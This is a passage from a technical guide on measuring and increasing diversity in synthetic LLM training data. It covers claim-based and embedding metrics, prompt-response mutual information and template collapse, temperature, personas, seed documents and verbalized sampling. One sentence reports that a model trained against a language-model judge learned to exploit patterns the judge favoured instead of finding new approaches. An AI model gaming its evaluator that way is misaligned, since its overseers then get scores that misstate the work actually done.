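To test PLDiv, Ba and colleagues took 400 instructions from the Dolly dataset and replaced between 10% and 75% of them with close neighbors of the ones they kept. PLDiv tracked the share of original instructions more closely than the Vendi score, distinct-n, self-BLEU and two other measures did.

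PLDiv has a serious weakness in detecting template collapse, because an exact copy merges at distance 0 and adds nothing to the score. For example, if a script reduces a set of story openings to three skeletons, each at distance 1 from the others, there are two merges at distance 1, and PLDiv is 0.5 whether the rows split 700/200/100 or 998/1/1. Ba and colleagues found a related problem in their own tests, where PLDiv followed human ratings of diversity less closely on a story-completion task in which 58% of the sets of ten responses contained exact duplicates. PLDiv is useful for finding missing kinds of text, but a measure that counts repeats, such as the Vendi score or the collision probability, is better for a dataset with one dominant skeleton.

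In factual text, the claims themselves may repeat. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates taken from real user requests. They used another model to split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million single claims. They grouped two claims as the same if each implied the other, then calculated the effective number of claims from the entropy of the groups.

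By this count, newer models were usually more varied, and small models were more varied than large ones. GPT-5 had the highest effective number of claims per topic of any model, at 2,621. The pages from the first 40 Google results had 3,110, which is probably an underestimate because the search sample was less complete. Giving models retrieved web text added about 657 effective claims on average.

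Wright and colleagues also correct for a bias that affects skeleton counts. A sample of 1,000 rows may contain nearly every skeleton from a narrow source but only a fraction of those from a varied one, so samples of equal size make the two sources look more alike than they are. The correction depends on coverage, the estimated chance that the next item belongs to a kind already seen. If 300 of 1,000 rows have a skeleton that appears only once, coverage is roughly 70%. Wright and colleagues shrink the better-covered samples until coverage is equal, then compare effective numbers.

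A model judge rated their groups 4.17 out of 5 for sharing the same information, and about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group. Grouping by embedding similarity alone missed only 0.4%, but its groups scored lower, at 3.48, because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. In one of their examples, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

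### When the embedding changes the verdict

The study's findings depended on whether it compared claims or embeddings. When Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average cosine similarity, the effects of model size and retrieved text disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. Web search still scored as more varied than the models.

Embeddings can also rank two sets in the wrong order. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct math solutions used the same approach. In one example, one pair used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while another pair used different methods with similar notation. Both embedding distance and word overlap scored the first pair as more diverse. Such errors probably occur because correct solutions to one problem share a lot of setup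 whatever their method, and because light rewording can move two solutions with the same method further apart than two with different methods.

Changing to another embedding model didn't fix this. Asking a language model to group solutions by approach worked better. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (80%). Using these groups, Lee and colleagues found that three training methods designed to preserve diversity left a 7-billion-parameter model with fewer approaches than ordinary reinforcement learning did. On a 3-billion-parameter model, only one of the three did worse. The language-model judge is safer for measurement than for training, because a model rewarded based on its judgments learned to exploit patterns the judge favored instead of finding new approaches.

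Even embeddings meant to capture the same thing can give different results. In tests by Su and colleagues, mean pairwise distance detected both the number of topics and their balance poorly with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5, it detected balance well but the number of topics poorly. An embedding trained to capture style could not detect differences in topic at all.

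Raw scores from different embedding models aren't comparable either, because each model has its own typical similarity for unrelated texts. For 1,000 unrelated texts, the Vendi score is 690 if the model gives every pair a similarity of 0.1, but 231 if it gives every pair 0.3. Scoring the same number of human reference texts with the same embedding model gives a baseline for that model.

Some results do hold up when the embedding model or diversity metric changes. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three embedding models on creative writing and found that they gave closely matching results. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) replaced average cosine distance with a Vendi score, and the estimated main effect of fine-tuning on diversity stayed negative.

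A developer can find out which situation applies with a few dozen test pairs. Half should share a skeleton but have different details, like the suitcase openings about Amara in Lisbon and Tomás in Osaka. The other half should share details but have different skeletons, like a suitcase opening and a bookshop opening that are both about Amara in Lisbon. If the embedding model puts the second kind of pair closer together, it is mostly responding to names and places, and a dataset with one skeleton and 1,000 names could score as highly varied. Replacing names and places with placeholders before embedding may fix this. If it doesn't, the developer can have a language model group the texts, then check a sample of the groups by hand.

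## Testing whether responses depend on their prompts

The measures in the last two sections compare responses with one another or with human text, but not with their prompts, so they can miss a dataset in which every prompt draws on the same pool of responses. Suppose a developer asks a model for advice on a lost passport, a noisy neighbor, a failed exam and a broken bicycle, and the model has eight stock replies such as "take a breath, list your options and ask someone you trust." Sampling one prompt repeatedly will produce eight different replies, so the responses will seem diverse, even though a reader couldn't tell from any of them which problem it was meant to solve.

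Mutual information measures what is missing here. For a prompt $X$ and a response $Z$, it is the average number of bits that the response reveals about its prompt:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The total entropy of the responses is exactly the sum of this and the conditional entropy, which is the variety among responses to one prompt:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

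The table applies this identity to four equally likely prompts, with all the replies available to a prompt equally likely too:

| Replies | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, shared by all four prompts | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Two for each prompt, not shared | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One for each prompt, not shared | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
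| One, shared by all four prompts | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When each of the four prompts has two replies of its own, a reply has probability 1/2 given its prompt and 1/8 overall. The ratio is 4, so the reply carries 2 bits of information about its prompt, exactly enough to identify it among the four. Total entropy is the same as for the eight stock replies, and conditional entropy is higher for the stock replies.

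Most models that overuse stock replies do so only part of the time. Wang and colleagues prove in *RAGEN-2* that if a share $\alpha$ of responses comes from a pool that ignores the prompt, the mutual information between prompts and responses falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its earlier value. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts with two replies each, but half the time the model picks any of the eight replies at random. Mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0.45, below the bound of 1 bit, because a reply no longer reliably identifies its prompt, while total entropy stays at 3 bits.

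### Scoring each response against every prompt

Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so a script can't estimate these probabilities by counting. Wang and colleagues use a language model's own probabilities instead:

1. Take a batch of $P$ prompts, with several responses to each.
2. Pair each response with every prompt in the batch, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens. This requires no new text.
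3. Find the prompt under which the response is most likely.

Retrieval accuracy is the share of responses for which step 3 finds the right prompt. If responses don't depend on their prompts, accuracy is at chance, which is 1/64 or 1.56% for a batch of 64. (The main training runs used batches of eight prompts, for which chance is 12.5%.)

Their other main score estimates mutual information directly. It is the log-probability of a response under its own prompt minus the log of its average probability over all the prompts in the batch. With $P$ prompts in the batch, the score for a whole response can't exceed $\log_2 P$ bits, or 6 bits for 64 prompts. To track the score during training, they divide it by the response's length and rescale it.

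Retrieval accuracy can be high even when responses are mostly template. If each token is on average 0.01 nats more likely under the right prompt than under a wrong one, the difference adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, which makes the right prompt about 150 times as likely as the wrong one. Accuracy near 100% is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, although accuracy near chance is still strong evidence of one.

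### Template collapse in RAGEN-2

Wang and colleagues use "template collapse" more narrowly, to mean high conditional entropy with low mutual information. They looked for it in models, mostly Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), math problems and the Countdown numbers game.

Without the remedy, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Checking the output format didn't help either, since some runs with almost perfectly formatted output had low mutual information.

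Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success rate. Entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. The +0.39 correlation is only moderate, and the score and success rate sometimes move in opposite directions. In one Sokoban comparison, training on half of the attempts at each prompt, chosen by reward, raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The score is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace testing the model on the task.

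#### Why low reward variance might cause it

In these runs the model typically attempts each prompt 16 times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from them. For a prompt $x$, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

Here $g_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the update that comes from rewards, $R$ is the reward, and $s$ is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. Cutting the reward variance to a quarter halves the largest possible size of $g_{\text{task}}$. The KL penalty and an entropy bonus still act on the model even when rewards vary little. Wang and colleagues argue that this constant pressure gradually erases the differences between prompts.

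To test the role of reward variance, they ranked Sokoban prompts by it and trained four models, each on one quarter of the ranking:

| Prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that low-variance prompts make poor training material, but the evidence that regularization does the damage is weaker. A KL penalty pulls the model toward its starting point, where responses may already depend on the prompt. In one of the comparisons, mutual-information scores stayed steady in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy, while the baseline's scores fell.

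#### Filtering prompts by reward variance

Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance, keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the batch's total variance, and train only on those. In one Sokoban run, this kept an average of 3.2 out of eight prompts. The table shows peak success rates without and with the filter. PPO, DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the models take text input unless the row mentions images.

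| Setup | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Math problems | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3B | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| DAPO, 3B | 16.2 → 21.3% | 66.8 → 68.9% | 90.8 → 93.6% | 95.7 → 97.3% |
| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 → 47.3% | 85.0 → 84.4% | 84.0 → 95.7% | 97.7 → 98.0% |
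| 3B with image input | 65.0 → 77.0% | 19.5 → 79.0% | not tested | not tested |

Across all 40 comparisons, which include other model sizes and families, the filter raised the peak in 30 and lowered it in 8. Each rate comes from 512 test prompts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The large gains are mostly on Sokoban and FrozenLake.

The filter works only if some prompts have much more reward variance than others. In one FrozenLake run, the variances were all similar, and filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Filtering also stopped helping when at least 80% of the moves in FrozenLake were random, because rewards then varied mostly by chance.

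Spreading the attempts over more prompts may achieve some of the same gain. In Sokoban, with 128 attempts per update, 16 attempts at each of eight prompts gave 15.6% success without the filter and 23.6% with it. One attempt at each of 128 prompts also gave 23.6%, without the filter. The best result, 27.4%, came from four attempts at each of 32 prompts with the filter.

### Applying the test to a dataset

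Wang and colleagues studied training runs, so using their method to audit a finished dataset extrapolates from their work. The entropy identity, the bound on mixing in a template and the scoring of responses against every prompt should still apply, since they require only prompts, responses and a model to score them. The explanation and the filter don't apply to a dataset without rewards. The +0.39 correlation doesn't apply either, because it comes from comparing reinforcement-learning runs, not students trained on different datasets.

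Unlike the original test, an audit may have to score responses with a separate open-weight model, because the model that wrote the data may be available only through a company's interface. Wang and colleagues warn that scores from a separate model are not exact entropies or mutual information unless its probabilities match those of the model that wrote the data. It is therefore safest to use the scores for comparison, for example with the same model's scores for human responses to the same prompts.

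The prompts in a batch should also come from one kind of task. If half of them ask for poems and half for proofs, the scoring model can rule out half the prompts for each response by task type alone, even if all the proofs follow one template. A batch of 64 prompts with four responses each requires 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 scores, which is manageable with a small model.

Copied details are a more serious problem. If a prompt asks for a story about Amara in Lisbon and the response begins "Amara arrived in Lisbon with one suitcase," the names alone identify the prompt. The chain rule separates the two sources of information:

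$$I(X;\text{text}) = I(X;\text{skeleton}) + I(X;\text{details} \mid \text{skeleton})$$

When four prompts each name a different person and the responses copy those names into the same skeleton, the mutual information between prompts and responses is 2 bits, the maximum. All of it comes from the names. As with embeddings, replacing the copied details with placeholders can fix this, but here they have to be replaced in the prompts as well as the responses.

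A low score after this step is sometimes acceptable. Any opening could suit a story about Amara in Lisbon, so assigning varied skeletons at random would be fine. But a worked solution should follow a method that fits its problem.

#### A related filter for synthetic code

The closest published use on synthetic datasets is by Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*. They measure how much easier a question is to predict once a model has seen the answer:

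$$\text{RMI} = \log \text{PPL}(Q) - \log \text{PPL}(Q \mid A)$$

PPL is perplexity, and RMI is reverse mutual information. One row in their data paired the prompt "Hi!" with a reply that began "compensated, let's get you the help you need." It scored −0.13, which means the reply made the prompt slightly harder to predict. At the other extreme, a question about converting a "gritty sulla matrix" scored 3.37 because the answer repeated the question's made-up jargon before giving generic code. That score means the answer made each token of the question about 29 times as likely on average.

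Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned a coding model on different quarters of about 310,000 rows, ranked by RMI among questions of similar perplexity. The model scored 72.6% on HumanEval+ (a coding benchmark) when trained on the third quarter from the bottom, the same as with the full dataset. It scored 67.7% with the lowest-RMI quarter, 70.1% with the highest-RMI quarter and 69.5% with a random quarter. They conclude that both extremes are harmful, but the top quarter did about as well as a random one, and each result comes from a single training run.

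The direction of the test matters too. True mutual information is symmetric, but RMI had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with a common score for how much the question helps predict the answer. RMI also compares each answer only with its own question, so it can't detect a skeleton that recurs across rows.

### Finding the tokens that ignore the prompt

Scores for whole responses don't show which words depend on the prompt. The simplest way to find out is to score every token twice, with and without the prompt. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, calculate the change for token $t$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$:

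$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The prompt changes the log-probability of each response token, and these changes sum to $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$ over the response. Mutual information is the average of this sum. In Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, the prompt changed the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01 when GPT-2 scored them. When two newer models scored them, the figure was about 28%.

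Some of these tokens aren't part of a template. After "famous scientist" and "Albert", for example, a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the prompt was. The test finds tokens that the prompt doesn't help predict, but it doesn't check whether the same words recur in other rows.

#### The shuffling test

An older method detects wording that recurs across rows. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied datasets that teach models to use software tools. They shuffled the responses in 1% of the rows so that they no longer matched their prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those rows. They then compared each token's loss (its surprise, $-\log p$) under the copy and the original, using correctly matched rows.

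The copy can still learn phrases that follow any prompt, but it can't learn anything useful about words that depend on the prompt. The method therefore labels a token boilerplate if its loss falls and reasoning if its loss rises.

One response in the data calls a function named `smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2`. The test labeled "smart_phones" as reasoning, and "I should call" and "amazon_api_v2" as boilerplate. When the function name appeared again in the field for the chosen action, the test labeled all of it boilerplate, because the model could copy it from the previous sentence. The boilerplate label therefore includes text copied from earlier in the response.

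Ye and colleagues report error rates of 0.82% and 2.62% on two datasets, but only for brackets, field names and other formatting that simple rules can identify. They didn't measure accuracy on connecting phrases, which people find hard to label consistently. Indirect evidence comes from training. Giving more weight to whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually reasoning, raised average benchmark scores from 52.5 to 59.3 for Llama 3 8B and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. When formatting rules replaced the shuffling test, the same weighting gave only 49.6 and 50.2, so the labels on the other tokens probably mattered. (Boilerplate also pulls down the average training loss, which makes that loss harder to interpret.)

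The method can fail when the boilerplate is varied. In a dataset of 100,000 rows with 1,000 equally common skeletons, a 1% sample contains each skeleton about once, so the copy has little chance to learn any of them. A larger sample would help, but the test is better suited to datasets with a few dominant templates.

### Dividing the entropy of step-by-step reasoning

Connecting phrases also affect entropy. When a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", it chooses whether to use a connecting word, which one to use, and what to say next. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these choices. They list 71 connectives, add formatting tokens, and call the whole list the scaffold. All other tokens count as content. If the next token is a scaffold token with probability $s$, its entropy is exactly

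$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^S + (1-s)\,H^C$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a scaffold token, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which scaffold token it is if so, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about which content token it is if not.

In their example, $H^C$ is 0.08 nats at the start of a new thought and 1.34 nats in the middle of a calculation. Suppose the new thought begins with a connective half the time, with eight equally likely options, while the calculation has a 5% chance of one particular connective:

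| Part of the entropy (nats) | New thought | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or content, $H_b(s)$ | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Which scaffold token, $s\,H^S$ | 1.04 | 0 |
| Which content token, $(1-s)\,H^C$ | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| Total | 1.77 | 1.47 |

Total entropy is higher at the start of the thought, even though the content there is almost fixed. A model could therefore keep its entropy high by varying its connectives while reasoning the same way every time.

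How much this matters depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane took the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and measured the share whose entropy came mainly from the scaffold. That share was 0–3% for GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of base models, but 26–41% for models trained on math or distilled from a reasoning model. The choice of scaffold token supplied 14.7% of average entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 20.9% in a student made by training that model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Instruction tuning the original Qwen model lowered the figure to 13.6%, so further training doesn't always raise it. The comparison uses released models, which may differ in other ways, and all the models in the study have 3 billion parameters or fewer.

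The connectives in the scaffold can steer the reasoning that follows. In the distilled student, the mutual information between a connective and the next content token was 0.81 nats, or 1.16 bits. Audits of reasoning data should therefore report the scaffold and content separately instead of keeping only the content.

There is also no evidence yet that training for content entropy works better. In small reinforcement-learning runs, Papamichalis and Ruane rewarded some models for total entropy and others for content entropy. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 43.2% with the total-entropy bonus, 38.0% with the content bonus and 39.6% with neither, and the differences were within the noise. In their related runs, all the attempts in most groups earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from under any of the three schemes.

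## Generating a more varied dataset

Repetition is cheapest to fix before most of the dataset exists. A developer can work in five steps:

1. Write down the axes on which the rows should vary, with a list of values for each.
2. Generate a pilot of about 1,000 rows.
3. Measure its repetition against human text written for the same task.
4. Change the prompts and run another pilot, until the results are acceptable.
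5. Spend the rest of the budget on the prompts that passed.

The choice of axes matters most. Varying the names and cities in a story opening changes only the details, so 1,000 combinations could all produce the suitcase skeleton. Varying the narrator, the kind of event or the form (a letter, an argument, a description of a room) is more likely to change the skeleton. If the dataset should resemble human writing, each value should appear about as often as it does in human texts.

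A pilot can show whether the axes add variety if it generates several rows for each combination of values, for example 20 rows for each of 50 combinations. Suppose each combination produces an effective number of 2.2 skeletons on average. If no two combinations shared a skeleton, the effective number for the whole pilot would be 50 × 2.2 = 110. If it is only 6, the 50 combinations multiply the variety by 6/2.2 ≈ 2.7, about as much as three combinations with no shared skeletons would. In that case, adding more values to the same axes probably won't help, and the developer needs different axes.

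For a dataset of 100,000 rows, each pilot costs about 1% of the budget. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows, so 30 near-duplicate pairs in the pilot would become about 300,000 in the full dataset. Checking some pilot rows for errors is also worthwhile, because every method below increases variety but reduces accuracy or realism, or costs more money.

### Why a higher temperature mostly changes the wording

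Raising the temperature is the easiest change to make. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the first token of a story determines its skeleton, with the usual 70/20/10 split. A later token has only one sensible choice, with probability 0.99, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.01 equally.

| Temperature | Suitcase / bookshop / lighthouse | Effective skeletons | Chance of the sensible token |
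|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70 / 20 / 10% | 2.2 | 99% |
| 1.2 | 65 / 23 / 13% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 59 / 25 / 16% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 52 / 28 / 20% | 2.8 | 9% |

The text becomes unreadable long before the three skeletons are equally common, and this setting can't make a fourth skeleton likely if the model gives it almost no probability. Only a few tokens in a text decide its idea, while temperature affects all of them. (Software can exclude unlikely tokens, which keeps the text readable but may also exclude rare openings.)

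Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in idea generation. They ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions that each proposed ten fitness products, and classified every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations that appeared from 89 to 97, while 99 people produced more than 200. At 2.0, the output was often garbled.

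Wording responds more reliably to temperature. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* found vocabulary at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model in English and all but one in Czech. In simulated conversations between models, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that diversity of meaning within a conversation generally peaked at intermediate temperatures and was lower at the highest temperature.

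Temperature can matter more when the whole answer is one word. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested word association, where people gave an average of 38.4 different first responses. At temperature 2, Mistral produced 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen produced only 2.6.

A more selective approach is to use a high temperature only for choosing the idea. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes sampling a short plan at temperature 1.2, then having the model write the full text from it at the default temperature, which takes two calls per row. Another option is to vary the language the model reasons in. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English at 2.0, and that mixing languages at a higher temperature increased diversity further.

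Users can't set the temperature on some models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, so any extra variety has to come from the prompts.

### Attributes and personas

The simplest way to vary prompts is to have a script insert a random value for each axis. A persona, which is an instruction to write as a particular person, varies many attributes at once.

Deng and colleagues compared "creative" personas, who were fitness entrepreneurs, with "ordinary" personas drawn at random from a public collection of invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also tried a list-then-revise prompt, which has the model write ten short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. The table shows how many of the 810 combinations each set of 99 sessions covered. The 99 human participants covered 208.

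| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| List, then revise | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas, list, then revise | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Newer models needed the help at least as much as GPT-4o did. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered an average of 4.2 of the 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Ordinary personas raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average to 13.1.

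Personas can reduce variety within a session. With an ordinary persona, GPT-4o added 0.88 new categories per idea instead of 1.02, probably because the persona influenced every later idea. A developer who requests one row per call avoids this problem. The list-then-revise prompt also reduces it, though the gain over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote its ideas one at a time.

Greater variety may also make a dataset less realistic. Covering 264 combinations when people cover 208 is useful for brainstorming, but it would be too much variety for a dataset meant to represent what people propose. The study also does not establish how personas affect the feasibility and usefulness of the ideas.

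### Seed documents

Another way to vary the input is to give the model a different real document for each row. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) does this to make training data for text classifiers. It starts with 50 or 100 labeled examples per class and uses each one to search a large collection of news articles or product descriptions. It keeps documents related to the example but not near-copies (cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.9). The teacher then rewrites each document as a new example with the desired label, for instance turning a description of a laptop microphone into a customer review.

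Seed documents supplied specifics that the teacher rarely produced on its own. The 8,000 product reviews generated by ordinary prompting with 32 examples mentioned 480 different organizations. Seed documents raised this to 2,718, compared with 3,943 in real reviews.

The next table gives the accuracy of student classifiers, averaged over six tasks:

| Training data | Llama 2 as teacher | Claude Instant as teacher |
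|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Seed documents without examples in the prompt | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| Prompt with 32 examples | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| Seed documents with 3 examples | 81.4% | 78.2% |

Using seed documents to add variety clearly improved the synthetic data from both teachers, but in these tests the data was still barely worth generating. A student trained only on the original labeled examples scored 80.3%. The full method beat that score by about one point with Llama 2 and fell below it with Claude Instant. Training on real datasets gave 89.4%.

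Divekar and Durrett also compared their method with AttrPrompt, which varies attributes such as topic, style and length. On a news-topic task with 6,000 rows, students trained on AttrPrompt's data reached 79.8% accuracy, while those trained on data from seed documents reached 84.6% with one teacher and 86.0% with the other. The data from seed documents also had less repeated wording. But AttrPrompt used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its teacher, so the gap may not come entirely from the documents.

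Using seed documents requires a collection close to the task, and adding them to prompts makes the prompts longer and so more expensive. Factual errors in the documents can also end up in the training data.

### Control variables and prompt forms

In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million fictional medical, legal, financial and personal records without any source documents. Each record starts from four control variables: a profile of the person, a type of record, the background situation and a format. For the last three, a model lists several candidates and a script picks one at random, so that the model's most likely choice isn't used every time.

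After the first draft, the model revises the record up to three times. Each revision has to score well on a combination of quality and its effect on the Vendi score of a sample of earlier records. To test the parts of this process, Kim and colleagues removed them and generated 500 records with each version:

| Version | Vendi score | Average cosine similarity | Two-word-sequence diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
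| Full process | 57.3 | 0.322 | 0.890 |
| No record type or format | 39.4 | 0.408 | 0.905 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.324 | 0.885 |
| Revision judged on quality alone | 50.1 | 0.354 | 0.863 |

Removing the record type and format cut the Vendi score by almost a third, while the diversity of two-word sequences rose slightly. The test removed both together, so either could account for most of the difference.

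Revising the records for quality alone made them less varied than leaving them unrevised. Adding diversity to the criterion reversed this, but some of that gain comes directly from selecting revisions partly for their Vendi score. The comparison between versions with and without record type and format is fairer because both used the same criterion.

Varying the type and format of the record a prompt requests is likely to add variety because it changes the task itself. For example, one prompt might ask for a billing statement and another for a support-group post. Yun and colleagues found that switching at random between chat formats adds little variety when the request stays the same.

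Whether a dataset's distribution is realistic depends on how its values are chosen. In Privasis, a script sampled ages, income classes and blood types evenly, although real blood types are far from equally common. A model chose the ethnicities and underrepresented East Asian and Latin American people. Individual records still looked realistic in a blind test, where reviewers judged 113 of 128 to be natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 human-written documents.

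The process requires several model calls per record. Generating 10,000 records with GPT-4.1 cost about $900, or 9 cents each.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability. Zhang and colleagues developed it to get around the effects of typicality bias. In their standard prompt, they request five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10.

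Their explanation is that each kind of request has its own most likely reply. A request for one joke returns the most typical joke, and a request for five returns a typical list. The most likely reply to a request for several answers with their probabilities should resemble the spread of answers in the pretraining data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its average stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

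In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding-based diversity as asking for one answer at a time. On poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after preference training, verbalized sampling retained 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting.

Asking for a list without asking for probabilities can produce much of the gain. The first three rows below show human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how much the two outputs in a pair differed. The last row shows the average accuracy of student models trained on 1,000 synthetic math questions.

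| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Math students | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

The list accounts for nearly all the improvement in jokes and about two-thirds of it in math. Without any fine-tuning, the math students averaged 32.8%, so training on questions written one at a time made them worse. Versions of verbalized sampling that add step-by-step thinking or ask for further batches in the same conversation reached 36.9% and 37.5%.

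*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, a plain request for up to 100 answers covered 92.4% of them with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o. Asking for probabilities as well raised coverage to 93.8% with Llama 8B but lowered it to 87.2% with GPT-4o. A pilot should therefore include a plain list request for comparison.

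The standard version lowered the quality of creative writing. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Quality also falls when a reply has to contain too many answers. For the math data, Zhang and colleagues asked for only five questions per call and had a separate model write the solutions, which is a sensible way to divide any task with long answers.

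### Dynamic Context Evolution

None of these methods stops separate calls from repeating ideas. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (April 2026), Ryan Lingo and Rajeev Chhajer added a memory shared between calls. They first had GPT-5 mini write 200 batches of five items without it. They counted an item in the last 50 batches as a near-duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of any item in the first 50. Near-duplicates made up 34% of the exam questions in the last 50 batches, compared with 8.4% of the creative writing prompts and 4% of the ideas for sustainable packaging.

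Their method adds three mechanisms:

- **Probability filter:** The model estimates how likely each idea is, and the script discards ideas at 0.10 or above.
- **Memory:** The script stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones with a similarity above 0.85 to any of them.
- **Changing prompts:** Each new prompt lists the ten latest ideas, five from crowded areas and the number of ideas in each category. It also uses one of four instructions in rotation: fill neglected categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint such as costing nothing.

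Lingo and Chhajer tested combinations of these on packaging ideas. They measured diversity by multiplying an idea's distance from the closest earlier idea by one minus its stated probability. "Retention" is the last batch's score divided by the first batch's.

| Method | Runs | Late near-duplicates | Retention | Clusters of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 3 | 5.6% | 20.4% | 2, 14 and 17 |
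| Probability filter | 2 | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14 |
| Memory | 1 | 0% | 26.1% | 9 |
| Changing prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 24.7% | 17 |
| Filter and memory | 3 | 0% | 22.1% | 2 |
| Changing prompts and memory | 1 | 0% | 25.8% | 19 |
| All three | 3 | 0% | 23.6% | 17, 18 and 18 |

(A single cluster count comes from one run, even where the other columns average several.)

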